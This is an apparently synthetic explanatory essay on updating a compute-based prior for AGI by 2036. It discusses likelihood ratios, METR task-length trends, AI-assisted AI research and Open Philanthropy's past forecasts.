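The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI will arrive by 2036 divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI won't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Raising a 10% prior (odds of 1 to 9) to 50% therefore requires a likelihood ratio of 9, and raising a 5% prior (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% requires a ratio of 19.

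Starting from the middle path's 5.6%, the ratio would have to be 17. Evidence has that ratio if, for example, it would appear in 85% of the possible futures in which AGI arrives by 2036 but in only 5% of the others. Starting from the updated mixture's 4.4%, the ratio would have to be 22.

A forecaster should avoid counting the growth of compute twice. The prior already includes that growth, so AI's improvement while compute grew 6,000-fold is weak evidence if people would have expected about the same improvement whether or not AGI was near. But nobody knew in 2020 what a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would produce. If it produces systems that can do much of a researcher's job, that is new information about how much compute AGI requires, even though compute was the cause. The forecaster should ask how surprising the results are given how much compute developers used.

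Extrapolating a trend in capabilities is riskier. The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete in half of their attempts. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The compute of the largest training run has doubled a little faster than that since 2020. If growth in compute drives the trend, the middle path's slowdown would stretch METR's doubling time to about ten months until 2030 and to about two years afterwards. Extending the seven-month trend through the 2030s assumes that compute keeps growing at its recent pace. Combining that extrapolation with a prior based on the middle path would mix two incompatible forecasts of compute.

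A result that beats the trend is better evidence. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours, which was more than the trend predicted. The trend already includes growth in compute, so compute can explain a result above the trend only if its growth had sped up.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the futures with AGI by 2036 would include such a result by now, compared with a tenth of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises the probability from 5.6% to 23%. A second result of the same strength would raise it to 60% if the two were independent. But advances in mathematics, programming and research come from the same systems and tend to occur together. If the second result adds a factor of only 1.5 once the first is known, the probability rises to 31%. Expert forecasts are largely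 reactions to these results, so treating them as further independent evidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

Evidence about AI research itself bears more directly on what happens next. Sarma and colleagues cite a workshop, whose findings were published in January 2026, where participants broadly agreed that leading AI companies were already using their own systems to speed up research. The participants disagreed sharply about how far this automation could go. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Outsiders can't easily measure this speedup, because the companies keep much of the most useful data private, such as how many experiments AI agents run.

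Together, this evidence plausibly gives a likelihood ratio between 10 and 20 in favor of AGI by 2036. We are much more likely to see systems that finish hours of programming work alone and help develop their successors if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is a century away. The ratio is not far higher because these systems still have weaknesses such as poor long-term memory, and many jobs depend on building up experience.

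Todd's figures require a ratio of nearly 40, which is harder to justify from test results alone. That ratio also needs an argument for why the remaining gaps will close so quickly. In Sarma and colleagues' summary, Amodei argues that AI systems good at programming and research will produce the next generation of models in a self-reinforcing loop. We can't judge that argument with the compute prior, but the prior does show how much Todd's figures depend on it.

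### How forecasters have treated the prior

Epoch AI's 2022 guide converted the central estimate into dates, with a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a 50% chance only after 2100. According to the guide, Davidson considers it a strength that the method measures how much past failure should matter, and a weakness that it is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. The guide concluded that AGI this century was at least plausible.

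Forecasts based on other methods have since moved to much earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date on Metaculus was about 2070 in 2020. The median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The compute prior has hardly moved, because faster growth in compute brought more failures along with more attempts.

Sarma and colleagues discuss the prior in an appendix and value it mainly as an outside check. Models based on the details of AI may all share the same mistake, whereas the prior relies on the history of other technologies. This use is sensible, but they misreport the prior's results. They put its central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, but Davidson's central forecast gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. A reader who trusted the review would think that the prior roughly agreed with the models it is supposed to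 check.

The prior also came up in a December 2025 argument about whether Open Philanthropy had been too slow to take AGI seriously. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, complained that Open Philanthropy's views had centred on Cotra's median of about thirty years. He argued that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 was no excuse, and compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

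One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, recalled that Davidson's prior implied a significantly longer wait than Cotra's report. The commenter doubted that this had much affected grants for technical research, because people prefer to act on the possibility that AGI is near, when their work can have more influence. When asked about timing, the commenter relied mostly on work that built on Cotra's report and on METR's measurements, and didn't mention the prior.
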